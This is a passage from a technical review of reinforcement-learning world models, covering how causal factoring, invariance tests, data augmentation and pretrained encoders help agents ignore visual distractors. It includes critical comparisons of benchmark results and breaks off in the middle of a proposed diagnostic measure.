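Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model would take a shortcut by adding a scoreboard to the image that showed the total reward so far. A model that only had to predict rewards could get them from the scoreboard without encoding the robot. RePo scored 873 with the scoreboard and 869 without it, and a decoder trained afterwards could reconstruct the robot's joints from the latent state but not the score. They attribute this to the model having to predict future rewards and latent states as well as the present reward.

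Results depend heavily on the size of the limit, ε. When ε was too small, the latent state lost information about the task and reward predictions got worse. When ε was too large, the model predicted the dynamics less accurately. Tightening the limit too early also hurt exploration, presumably because the model discarded information before the agent had learned that it affected the reward. Sun and colleagues, who developed HRSSM, list sensitivity to such settings as a weakness of RePo.

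An encoder that ignores the backgrounds seen in training may not ignore new ones. Zhu and colleagues trained RePo on plain backgrounds and then switched to video backgrounds. They had to retrain the image encoder, using ten pairs of matching recordings with the old and new backgrounds, to recover nearly the full score within 50,000 steps. They left the dynamics model and the policy unchanged.

### Empowerment with a causal graph

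Two methods from 2025 combine empowerment with learned causal links. Cao and colleagues use the first, Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL), to collect data for correcting a causal graph. Its exploration policy favours actions that have more empowerment under a dynamics model masked by the graph than under a dense one.

In practice, the researchers drop two entropy terms from this difference and keep only the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The agent then looks for actions for which these predictions differ. Such actions help test the graph, but they don't necessarily give the agent the most control.

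ECL helped most on the hardest of the three chemical graphs from CDL's experiments. The F1 score, which combines the share of true edges found with the share of predicted edges that are correct, rose from 0.94 with CDL to 0.97 with ECL. All the gain came from finding more true edges, with ECL finding 97% and CDL 92%. When a sparsity penalty replaced CDL's test, ECL raised the score from 0.85 to 0.93. GRADER, another causal method, reached 0.98 on the same graph without empowerment.

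*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second method, CIP. CIP estimates how strongly each state variable and each component of the action affects the reward. It then weights the empowerment term so that control counts mainly for the components that affect the reward.

CIP also creates extra training data by taking variables with no direct link to the reward and swapping their values between recorded transitions. The paper calls these variables "uncontrollable", although the agent may well control them. Swapping them is risky if they influence the reward through other variables. For example, swapping the state of a timer but not of the traffic light it operates would produce transitions that can't occur.

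Cao and colleagues tested CIP on eight movement tasks with numerical observations. Removing the empowerment term lowered the average score on every task, though often only slightly. The clearest drops were from 12,594 to 10,986 on HalfCheetah and from 936 to 785 on Hopper Stand. But plain SAC also scored 936 on Hopper Stand, so empowerment only made up for a loss caused by the rest of the method on that task.

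### Control or reward?

For the delivery robot at the crossing, the two pressures would ideally lead to these choices:

| | One-step empowerment alone | Reward bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| **Position** | Kept | Kept |
| **Headlamp** | Kept | Dropped |
| **Traffic light** | Dropped | Kept |
| **Weather bonus** | Dropped | Kept |
| **Advertising screen** | Dropped | Dropped |

A reward bottleneck, like DBC, has nothing to learn from until rewards differ, whereas empowerment can direct the agent to its wheels and headlamp before then. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that RePo's dynamics model is specific to its task, and suggest training it to predict several rewards at once.

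InfoPower and CIP use both pressures but combine them differently. InfoPower adds them, so its objective favours representing the headlamp as well as the traffic light. CIP uses one to weight the other, so its agent gets almost no bonus for practising with the headlamp if it doesn't affect the reward. If the robot later has to signal with the headlamp, InfoPower's model may already represent it, while CIP's agent may have little experience of using it.

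## Does training in several environments remove spurious features?

A reward bottleneck keeps any feature that predicts the reward, including a background colour that just happens to coincide with it. A model trained in one environment may be unable to distinguish such a spurious correlation from a cause, but data from several environments can be used to check which relationships stay the same.

### A parcel and a coloured wall

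Suppose a robot faces two shelves and earns a reward for reaching towards the one with a parcel on it. A lamp usually turns the wall blue when the parcel is on the left and yellow when it is on the right. This pattern holds 95% of the time in one training warehouse and 80% in another.

Pooled training mixes the two sets of data, so with equal amounts of each, the colour matches the rewarded side 87.5% of the time. If the robot always saw the parcel clearly, the parcel's position would predict every reward and the colour would add nothing. But if the parcel is small, the encoder might read its position correctly only 85% of the time in either warehouse. When colour and position disagree, the odds would then favour the colour by 7 (0.875/0.125) to about 5.7 (0.85/0.15), so the best pooled predictor would follow the colour. In a third warehouse where the colour matches only 20% of the time,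 that predictor would be right 20% of the time, compared with 85% for one that used the position.

An invariance test compares each feature's accuracy across the warehouses instead of mixing them. It rejects the colour because its accuracy changes from 95% to 80%, and accepts the position reading because it is 85% accurate in both.

Rejecting the colour can also reduce accuracy. In a new warehouse where the colour matched 90% of the time, the robot would do better to follow it. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* about a classifier that tells cows on grass from camels on sand.

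### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a procedure called *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. ICP tests, for every subset of the candidate variables, whether the target depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. It returns only the variables that all the passing subsets share. If the environments don't change how the target responds to its direct causes, those causes form a passing subset, so ICP may miss some of them but rarely returns a variable that isn't a direct cause.

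The table applies ICP to the warehouses, assuming that the robot sees the parcel clearly and that the parcel is on the left 50% of the time. The percentages show how often each subset predicts the rewarded side.

| Variables | First warehouse | Second warehouse | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| **Colour** | 95% | 80% | No |
| **Position** | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| **Both** | 100% | 100% | Yes |

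The empty subset passes too, so the passing subsets have no variable in common and ICP returns no variables. But if the parcel is on the left 50% of the time in the first warehouse and 70% in the second, the rewarded side has a different distribution in each, so the empty subset fails and ICP returns the position.

If the view of the parcel were blurred, a reading of "left" would be correct 85% of the time in the first warehouse but 93% in the second, because the parcel is on the left more often there. The reading would then fail the test along with the colour. ICP therefore needs data on the causes themselves, and noisy readings may not be enough.

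### The ancestors of reward

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) apply ICP to reinforcement learning. Their environments share latent states, dynamics and reward but produce different observations, for example because the wall colour or camera angle changes. Each observation still reveals the latent state.

If variables influence one another only from one step to the next, and each environment changes a single variable that is not an ancestor of the reward, then the reward's direct causes and all their ancestors provably form a valid abstraction, a bisimulation, in every environment. An action-sufficient state representation keeps the same variables. In cart-pole, they include the velocities of the cart and pole as well as the position and angle that predict the present reward.

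At the delivery robot's crossing, the reward-relevant factors include the traffic light and its timer. A method that splits the scene by controllability drops the light because the robot can't control it, though the method can learn from a single environment if the robot's actions vary. Zhang and colleagues' method can keep the light, but it needs data from several environments, with each transition labeled by the environment it came from.

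### A linear and a deep algorithm

The linear algorithm, for cases where the state variables are known, works backwards from the reward:

1. It runs ICP with the reward as the target and keeps the variables that ICP returns.
2. It runs ICP again with each of those variables as the target.
3. It repeats this until no new variables appear.

At the crossing, the first pass should find the light, and the second should find the light's timer. But ICP tests every subset of the variables for each target, and 20 variables have more than a million subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a non-empty invariant subset exists is NP-hard with two environments and linear relationships. No algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

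The theorem and ICP also have conflicting requirements for the environments. If only variables outside the reward's ancestors change, and the agent behaves the same everywhere, then the reward has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty subset passes the invariance test and ICP returns no variables. If the environments change how an ancestor evolves, ICP can find the right variables, but Zhang and colleagues note that the abstraction no longer gives a single model valid for all the environments. Starting the agent in different situations could provide the variation ICP needs without changing the dynamics.

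For images, their deep algorithm learns two encodings. The first, φ, has one dynamics model for all environments and also predicts the reward. The second has a separate model for each environment. A decoder combines them to predict the next image, and a classifier C tries to identify the environment from φ alone. Training minimises

image error + α_R · reward error − α_C · H(C(φ))

where H is entropy, so the last term rewards φ for leaving the classifier uncertain.

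This term favours features that are equally common in every environment, whereas ICP favours features that predict the target in the same way in every environment. If the parcel is on the left half the time in both warehouses, the wall is also blue half the time in both. The colour then does not help identify the warehouse, so the term does not discourage an encoder from storing only the colour. If the parcel is on the left more often in one warehouse, its position does help identify the warehouse, so the term discourages storing the true cause.

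### Tests of the two algorithms

Zhang and colleagues first tested the linear algorithm on three variables, the third of which influenced neither of the others. They trained in three environments with different noise on every variable, including the two that the abstraction had to keep. The algorithm dropped the third variable, and its predictions did not change when the researchers set that variable to new values. A predictor that used all three variables gave the third a small weight, so the predictor's error grew without limit as that variable's values became more extreme. CDL later showed the same kind of failure in dense models.

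The other tests used the deep algorithm, with two training environments and ten runs each:

- **Cheetah Run with new background colours.** The algorithm predicted the dynamics more accurately than a model trained on the pooled data or a version of itself trained in one environment.
- **Cheetah Run with a new camera angle.** The task was to imitate an expert's actions. The algorithm's test error increased during training, but more slowly than that of the single-environment and pooled baselines.
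- **Cart-pole with a misleading copy.** The researchers added a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 and 2 in the training environments and by 3 in the test. They also added noise to the true variable, which made the copy more attractive. The gap between training and test scores was much smaller than for soft actor-critic trained on the pooled data.

Only the cart-pole test trained a policy by reinforcement learning, and it used numerical observations. The Cheetah tests show that φ can help with prediction and imitation from images, but they don't show that an agent can learn φ while it explores.

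### Too few environments

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced, extends ICP's idea to learned features. It looks for an encoder φ on which one final layer w is the best predictor in every environment. In practice it minimises the sum over environments e of

Rₑ(w, φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w, φ)‖²

where Rₑ is the prediction error. The gradient ∇_w Rₑ is zero when no small change to w would improve the predictions in e. A predictor that uses only the wall colour would need a larger weight in the first warehouse than in the second, so no single weight makes both gradients zero.

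*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, in classification with linear models, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features, and otherwise relies on some spurious features. A background with 20 such dimensions would require at least 21 environments. For nonlinear models, the paper proves that a predictor can nearly satisfy IRM's objective and still get almost everything wrong when the spurious correlations reverse. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, and two environments were often enough in the original IRM experiments. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, IRM was hard to tune and did worse than their own algorithm on both Cheetah backgrounds and cart-pole.

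More environments help only if they differ in ways that expose the spurious features. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a variable that has the same value in every training environment. An abstraction that includes it passes every test in those environments, but may fail when the value changes. A spurious correlation that is the same in every environment is just as hard to detect. If the wall colour matched the rewarded side 95% of the time in both warehouses, it would pass as invariant. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a related point for linear-Gaussian data, where large changes in some spurious features can leave certain combinations of them almost unchanged.

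An agent can also model the changes instead of discarding them. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CSR, a method that stores what differs between tasks, such as a game's background colour, in a separate variable. In a new task, CSR first re-estimates that variable, and it adds new state variables only if the new estimate doesn't explain the data. CSR therefore needs some experience in the new task, whereas an invariant predictor should work there immediately.

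### Correlations that the agent creates

An agent's own behaviour can create a spurious correlation that is the same in every environment. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*. In one example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. A trained agent always takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal.

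The researchers trained agents with PPO and then added ice that made the agents slip from one path to the other. They could no longer choose the correct goal. Training in more mazes with different wall colours wouldn't necessarily help, because if an agent took the same two paths in every maze, its location would predict the goal equally well in all of them.

More varied behaviour can break the correlation. DQN, which learns from stored transitions collected under many earlier policies, remained optimal in all three grid worlds. In the maze, its performance declined when it stored only the last 10,000 transitions instead of 100,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented its performance from declining in the maze, but wasn't enough in a task where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

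Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proposes a further remedy based on the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the situation. If the encoder merges several situations, the advantage of a state and action equals

(1 − p) × (its value − the average value of the alternatives)

where p is how often that state and action occur among the merged ones. A habit with p = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1, while a rare exception with p = 0.1 gets 0.9. In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar paths, while agents trained on plain action values did not. PPO normally uses advantages too, yet it failed in the 2023 tests, so they are not a complete solution. Suau found that batch size and the scaling of the advantages also affect what the agent learns.

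### Spurious cues in recent agents

Reinforcement learning can teach language models spurious cues too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They added a label resembling a web index reference to all of the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. After training, adding the label to school-level mathematics problems raised the share of unnecessary searches from 0.9% to 40.1%.

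Splitting these training data into several environments would not have exposed the label as spurious, because the label matched the type of question every time. The researchers instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The penalty eliminated the effect without lowering accuracy, but it required a judge that could already identify when a search was necessary.

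A problem similar to the coloured wall has also occurred on a real robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour. With the colour associated with horizontal pulling, the robot succeeded in 44% of trials. It often failed because it pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. Identifying the demonstrations that caused these failures and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. This was imitation learning, but it shows that changing the data can weaken a spurious correlation without an invariance test.

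### Matched clean and noisy scenes

Researchers who control the images can vary the distractors while keeping everything else the same. Shen, Chen and colleagues did this in *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) for three tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They added up to eight recoloured copies of the target object, or of the whole arm and cube, with movements taken from other recordings. They paired each noisy image with a clean one from the same moment.

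Their model, ConfigWM, receives a noisy image and a short description such as "red ball". Its encoder learns to predict the features of the clean image, which shows only the described object and its surroundings. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a dynamics model on its output. The table shows success rates when the dynamics model was trained and run with the same number of distractors. DINOv2-WM uses the same dynamics model with a standard pretrained image encoder.

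| Task | Distractors | LeWM | DINOv2-WM | ConfigWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two rooms** | None | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| | Eight | 41% | 53% | 94% |
| **Pushing a block** | None | 81% | 59% | 49% |
| | Eight | 6% | 4% | 36% |
| **Moving a cube** | None | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| | Eight | 53% | 53% | 68% |

With eight distractors, the two models other than ConfigWM did no better than chance on the cube task, where random actions succeed in 53% of trials. ConfigWM kept most of its performance in all three tasks, although LeWM was much better at pushing the block when there were no distractors.

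ConfigWM did about equally well when its dynamics model trained only on clean scenes. But its encoder had already trained on scenes with every number of distractors, so this result doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of clutter.

The description affects what the encoder keeps. When it named the wrong object, average success with distractors fell from 68% to 32%, close to the 29% for random actions. But the baselines received neither descriptions nor matching clean images, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. ConfigWM also needs someone to specify which object matters. In the two-room task, the agent could in principle find its own ball by checking which one responds to its actions, but the comparison didn't include SMWM or CF-JEPA, which learn from that signal.

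## Does factoring beat data augmentation and pretrained encoders?

Researchers can also make an agent less sensitive to distractors without factoring its latent state. They can randomly augment the training images, use an encoder pretrained on a large set of other images, or stop training the model to reconstruct every pixel. These methods are mostly simpler than a factored model, so factoring is worth the effort only if it adds to what they achieve.

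### Crops, borrowed encoders and filters

*Data augmentation* means changing the training images in ways that shouldn't affect the task. CURL, a model-free method, takes two random crops of the same image and trains its encoder to give them similar codes that differ from the codes of other images' crops. DrQ-v2 shifts each training image by a few pixels and otherwise trains an ordinary model-free agent. A crop moves the whole picture a little, as a shaking camera does, so an encoder that gives both crops the same code has learned to ignore camera shake. But both crops show the same frame of a background video, so matching them doesn't train the encoder to ignore the video.

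Augmentation also requires someone to know which changes are harmless. Randomly changing hues would help the delivery robot ignore the advertising screen's colours, but it would also train the robot to ignore whether the traffic light is red or green.

The second remedy is a *frozen pretrained encoder*, whose weights stay fixed while the agent learns. DINO-WM, the baseline in *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026), uses a general-purpose image encoder called DINOv2, which divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. DINO-WM trains only a model that predicts how these numbers change with the agent's actions. To reach a goal image, it searches for actions whose predicted numbers are close to those of the goal image.

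The remaining alternatives change what a world model predicts. RePo, HRSSM, MInCo and DreamerPro drop pixel reconstruction. DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer, instead predicts which of a set of learned prototypes an image resembles. *TaskSense* keeps reconstruction but filters the image first.

### What the distractor tests contain

Most comparisons use simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Wang and colleagues, who developed Denoised MDP, tested Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher in four versions:

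| Version | What changes | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Nothing | None |
| **Video** | Greyscale video replaces the background | None |
| **Video and noisy sensor** | The brightness of a patch of the video also disturbs a sensor | Adds noise |
| **Video and shaking camera** | The whole picture also drifts in a smooth random walk | None |

Liu and colleagues list no controllable, reward-irrelevant factors for any of these versions, so none has anything like the robot's headlamp, which the agent can control but doesn't need. This means the tests can't show whether a four-way split is better than one that only separates the agent from its surroundings.

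Other tests use colour videos as backgrounds, or put photographs of real homes behind a robot arm. Some researchers instead train an agent with one background and test it with another, which measures a different ability.

### The 2022 results

The table shows average scores over the three tasks, with five training runs per method. Denoised MDP, TIA and Dreamer normally train their policies on imagined sequences. Wang and colleagues also trained policies on Denoised MDP's latent state with SAC, the algorithm CURL uses.

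| Version | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | Denoised MDP with SAC | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 801 | 770 | 849 | 587 | 417 |
| **Video** | 598 | 407 | 228 | 310 | 478 |
| **Video and noisy sensor** | 563 | 261 | 212 | 288 | 354 |
| **Video and shaking camera** | 254 | 152 | 99 | 187 | 390 |

Dreamer did best without distractors, Denoised MDP did best with video distractors, and CURL did best when the camera shook. Wang and colleagues suggest that random crops gave CURL extra information about the form of the noise. That is a fair objection to comparing CURL and Denoised MDP as equals, but a robot's designer often knows that the camera will shake and can use that information too.

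When both methods trained their policies with SAC, CURL beat Denoised MDP in all three versions with distractors. Denoised MDP's lead in the other comparison therefore depends on training the policy inside its world model, and CURL has no world model. The SAC comparison isn't perfectly matched either, because the two methods use different networks and losses.

Several of the gaps are also small relative to the spread between runs. On the video version, the standard deviations were 118 for Denoised MDP, 114 for CURL and 225 for TIA. With five runs each, Denoised MDP's lead over CURL is about 1.6 standard errors and its lead over TIA about 1.7, so either lead could be due to chance. Its lead over Dreamer is more than five standard errors.

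CURL's results look unstable. It scored higher with a video background than without one, which is hard to explain unless some runs on the plain tasks failed. Its lead with the shaking camera came from Walker and Reacher, while on Cheetah Denoised MDP scored 294 to CURL's 169.

Most of the baselines ran without augmentation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation strongly improves performance, and they removed it from PI-SAC, another model-free method, to isolate its main idea. This makes sense for comparing training objectives, but the table can't show whether factoring still helps an agent that uses augmentation.

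### IFactor on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues ran IFactor and DreamerPro on these tasks and took the other baselines' scores from the Denoised MDP paper. Averaging their results over the three tasks gives:

| Version | IFactor | DreamerPro |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 921 | 889 |
| **Video** | 818 | 610 |
| **Video and noisy sensor** | 665 | 350 |
| **Video and shaking camera** | 559 | 398 |

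IFactor beat every method in the 2022 table, including CURL when the camera shook. This is the best result for factoring on these tasks. But DreamerPro, which doesn't divide its latent state, matched Denoised MDP with video and CURL with the shaking camera. Dropping reconstruction therefore worked about as well as Denoised MDP's split when there was video, and about as well as random crops when the camera shook.

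The comparison favours IFactor in one respect, because Liu and colleagues chose the weights of its KL terms according to the distractor. All four blocks had the same weight on the plain tasks. The reward-relevant blocks had four times the weight of the others with video, and eight times with the noisy sensor. Someone who doesn't know what kind of distractor to expect couldn't choose these settings in advance.

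IFactor's lead on the plain tasks suggests that some of its advantage comes from other parts of the system, though some may be chance, since each task had only three runs. On Walker with video, IFactor scored 917 and DreamerPro 909, so nearly all of IFactor's lead on the video tasks came from Cheetah and Reacher.

### Later models without reconstruction

Sun and colleagues, who developed MInCo, compared it with Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDP, Iso-Dream, RePo and HRSSM on six movement tasks with video backgrounds. MInCo outperformed the three factored models (TIA, Denoised MDP and Iso-Dream). Adding video lowered MInCo's average score across the six tasks from 850 to 819, RePo's from about 832 to 694, and Dreamer's from 809 to 255.

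When Sun and colleagues kept the weight on MInCo's dynamics loss constant instead of raising it during training, performance fell sharply. Removing the inverse dynamics loss, the only component that favours what the agent controls, made little difference on easy tasks and a modest difference on hard ones. Raising the weight during training also improved plain Dreamer, and matching the encodings of shifted copies of an image improved RePo. Most of MInCo's advantage therefore seems to come from augmentation and better-balanced training rather than from separating factors by cause.

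The test with a robot arm in front of photographed homes is less clear. After 100,000 steps, Sun and colleagues, who developed HRSSM, reported these scores with standard deviations:

| Method | Lifting a cube | Turning a tap |
|---|---|---|
| **HRSSM** | 284 ± 85 | 278 ± 97 |
| **TIA** | 274 ± 173 | 47 ± 23 |
| **Denoised MDP** | 155 ± 71 | 71 ± 27 |
| **RePo** | 83 ± 22 | 92 ± 88 |

HRSSM clearly did better at turning the tap, but TIA matched it at lifting the cube. These scores come from early in training, and in the later VIBES study a large enough DreamerV3 scored more than twice as high on both tasks. Part of HRSSM's lead may also come from its newer base model, since it builds on DreamerV3 while the original factored models build on Dreamer's first two versions.

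### TaskSense: filtering before encoding

In *TaskSense*, a small network selects which parts of the image reach the encoder. It divides the 64 × 64 pixel image into an 8 × 8 grid and uses the previous latent state to set a probability for each square. During training, the model samples a value between 0 and 1 for each square and multiplies that square's pixels by it. The encoder also receives the grid of values, so it can distinguish a dark object from a square that the filter has dimmed.

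A penalty on the average probability pushes the filter to let less through. Letting nothing through would minimize this penalty, so the encoder's features must also predict the agent's last action. On Cheetah Run, the resulting filter kept the legs and suppressed both the torso and the background.

The table compares *TaskSense* with DreamerV3 after 500,000 steps, across five runs. The background at each step was a random frame from a set of videos.

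| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, distractors | DreamerV3, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartpole Swingup** | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| **Cheetah Run** | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| **Hopper Hop** | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| **Walker Stand** | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| **Walker Walk** | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| **Walker Run** | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| **Average** | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

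With distractors, nearly all of the improvement came from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Both methods failed on Cartpole and Hopper. Without distractors, *TaskSense* scored 250 points below DreamerV3 on Walker Run and 130 below on Cheetah Run, although the paper describes its scores as matching DreamerV3's on nearly all tasks. The filter may remove something needed for fast running.

Random masking may account for some of the improvement. In the ablation study, replacing the sampled mask values with fixed probabilities lowered performance considerably on both tasks. The paper's explanation is that sampling exposes the model to many partial views of the scene, as augmentation also does. The study compared the method only with DreamerV3, and not with a baseline that used masks chosen independently of the task.

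The paper also warns that things that reveal the action may differ from things that matter for later reward, such as the traffic light.

### CausalDreamer: four groups on a frozen tokenizer

Jha and colleagues add the four-way split to a large world model that has already been trained. The model's *tokenizer* compresses each video frame into 4,096 numbers and stays frozen. Four new networks each read all 4,096 numbers and output a group of 1,024. The two "controllable" networks also receive the last action, and a reward predictor reads only the two "reward-relevant" groups. The new networks train to minimise

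‖Q(z) − v‖² + 0.1 × (error in the predicted reward)

Here v is the tokenizer's description of the frame, z is the four groups together, and Q is a decoder that turns z back into v. The researchers then retrain the original dynamics model to predict z instead of v.

This loss doesn't force the groups to hold different information. It trains the reward-relevant groups to predict the reward, but it doesn't penalise reward information in the other two. No loss enforces the split by controllability, so the controllable networks can ignore the action they receive, and the "uncontrollable" networks can extract the robot's pose from the frame. Limited space in each group discourages storing everything four times, but it doesn't determine which information each group stores. The dynamics model weakens the separation further, because the action can affect its prediction of every group and its own reward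 predictor uses all four. Jha and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and suggest penalties like those in Denoised MDP and IFactor.

Jha and colleagues did find some separation by reward. They rendered two tasks with different backgrounds but identical movements and rewards, and measured which numbers in the representation changed. In CausalDreamer, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the tokenizer's output. The other 21% and 26% fell in groups that should have ignored the background. They didn't test whether the controllable groups captured the effects of actions.

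To test planning, they ran 20 episodes per task, scored from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen in training** | 10 | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| **New background** | 2 | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| **New object** | 1 | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| **New maze layout** | 3 | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| **New environment** | 4 | 0.028 | −0.055 |

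CausalDreamer averaged higher on the six altered tasks because of its scores on those with a new background or object. It did worse on all three new mazes.

Most of the improvement on the training tasks came from one task, in which a robot finger turns an object. Without it, the averages are 0.195 and 0.187. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests, and with 20 episodes per task, a difference of 0.008 is very weak evidence that one method is better.

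They also trained a *matched control*, the original dynamics model with the same amount of extra training but without the four groups. It averaged 0.167 on the training tasks, so the extra training alone doesn't explain CausalDreamer's 0.199. However, the control's score comes from only the first 10 of the 20 episodes per task, and the researchers didn't run it on the altered tasks, where CausalDreamer's advantage was largest.

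Besides the four-way split, the control also leaves out the training of CausalDreamer's new networks, which included a reward signal that shaped the description of each frame. A fairer control would use the same four networks and the same loss, but give the action to all four networks and give the reward predictor every group as input. If that version also scored 0.199, the four-way split would not be the cause of the improvement.

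### Do pretrained encoders ignore the background?

*GIRL* (2026) argues that DINOv2 suits scenes with distractors because its summary of a whole image changes little with the background but sharply with a body's posture. Toso and colleagues looked at the features of individual patches instead and found that, in a maze task, the direction in which they varied most mainly represented the background and layout. The two observations are compatible because an encoder can separate an object from its background and still describe both. A planner that measures the distance to a goal image across all of these features will therefore react to a new background.

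Researchers trained DINO-WM on a maze with one background, then tested it with the background recoloured or with moving dots added. In relative terms, these changes reduced its 80% success rate by 21.5% on average, and a strong colour gradient reduced it by 40%. They also trained a version with altered backgrounds in 40% of its data. Mild changes did not lower this version's success rate, but the strong gradient, which was unlike the backgrounds in its training data, still lowered it by 22%.

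Their own model adds a small encoder on top of DINOv2 that reduces each patch from 384 numbers to 32 and is trained with a bisimulation loss without the reward term. Its success rate was 78% on the original background and slightly higher on average after the changes. When the image encoder was also trained from scratch, the success rate was 68% on the original background and fell by an average of 29.4% after the changes, so pretraining clearly helped.

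It is less clear that bisimulation filtered out the distractors. An encoder could satisfy the bisimulation formula by giving every state the same code, as with DBC before the first reward. The researchers therefore add a second term that keeps the codes spread out, except along the directions they expect to represent the background. That term may do much of the filtering, and it relies on knowing which directions the encoder uses for distractors.

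On PushT, with only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM succeeded in 48% of trials on the original background and the new model in 36%. Across the changed scenes, DINO-WM averaged about 25% and the new model about 33%. The filter therefore reduced success on the familiar scene but made the model more robust to changes. *Cleanly-DINO* (2026) reports a similar gain in robustness for policies trained with SAC. Policies using raw or filtered DINOv2 features started at the same level, but when the scene's appearance changed, those using raw features lost about twice as much performance.

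A robot navigation test gives better evidence about pretraining itself. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object in each of five simulated houses, then changed the appearance of the walls, floors, lighting, sky and objects and added clutter. The floor plan, goal location and starting positions stayed the same. The table shows success rates over 25 runs per agent. PPO is model-free, and TD-MPC2 plans with a world model that doesn't reconstruct images. MAE and I-JEPA are two other pretrained encoders.

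| Agent | Training house | After all changes |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| **PPO with colour augmentation** | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| **PPO with frozen MAE** | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| **PPO with frozen I-JEPA** | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| **PPO with frozen DINOv2** | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| **DreamerV3** | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| **TD-MPC2** | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| **TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2** | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The comparison between the three frozen encoders is especially fair because PPO trained the same kind of small network on top of each. DINOv2 helped far more than the other two, so a pretrained encoder isn't enough by itself. Colour augmentation made no reliable difference. DreamerV3 reconstructs images and still kept most of its performance, though its averages include five runs that never learned the training house.

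Srivastava and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. New walls, floors and ceilings lowered success the most, from an average of 0.94 across all agents to 0.66. For plain PPO, replacing just the goal object with another of the same type was equally harmful. Success fell from 0.94 to 0.58, although the overall distribution of colours in the image hardly changed. PPO had apparently learned to recognise one particular object, a failure that a distractor test would miss if it only replaced the background.

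Freezing an encoder can also remove detail that a robot needs. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing DINOv2 lowered the success rate on robot manipulation tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%. An encoder trained from scratch with the policy reached 78.1%. Precise manipulation may depend on small differences in position that don't matter for finding a bed.

None of these studies of pretrained encoders included Denoised MDP or IFactor. CF-JEPA's comparison with LeWM and SMWM didn't include a pretrained encoder. The test of configurable perception used DINOv2 as a baseline but included no model that splits the scene by cause.

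### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

The fairest comparisons so far change only one part of a system, as Srivastava and colleagues did when they compared three frozen encoders. Luo and colleagues tested bisimulation metrics in the same way and found that most of the benefit came from other parts of the system. No equivalent test has compared factoring with both data augmentation and pretrained encoders.

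Such a test could start from one world model and switch three things on or off: the four-way split, random image shifts, and a pretrained encoder. All eight combinations would need the same policy algorithm, number of parameters, amount of experience and tuning effort. The models without the split would also need the same reward and inverse dynamics losses as the models with it, because those losses can help on their own.

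The test scenes would have to include all four kinds of information. A headlamp would test whether the agent can discard information about something it controls, and a traffic light would test whether it keeps information about something it doesn't control. The scenes would also need distractors that never appeared in training.

Scores alone would not show why one version did better. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, propose a measure that could help. They give a world model a clean sequence of images and an altered copy, predict H steps ahead from each with the same actions, and calculate

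√( (1/H) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − z̃ₖ‖² )

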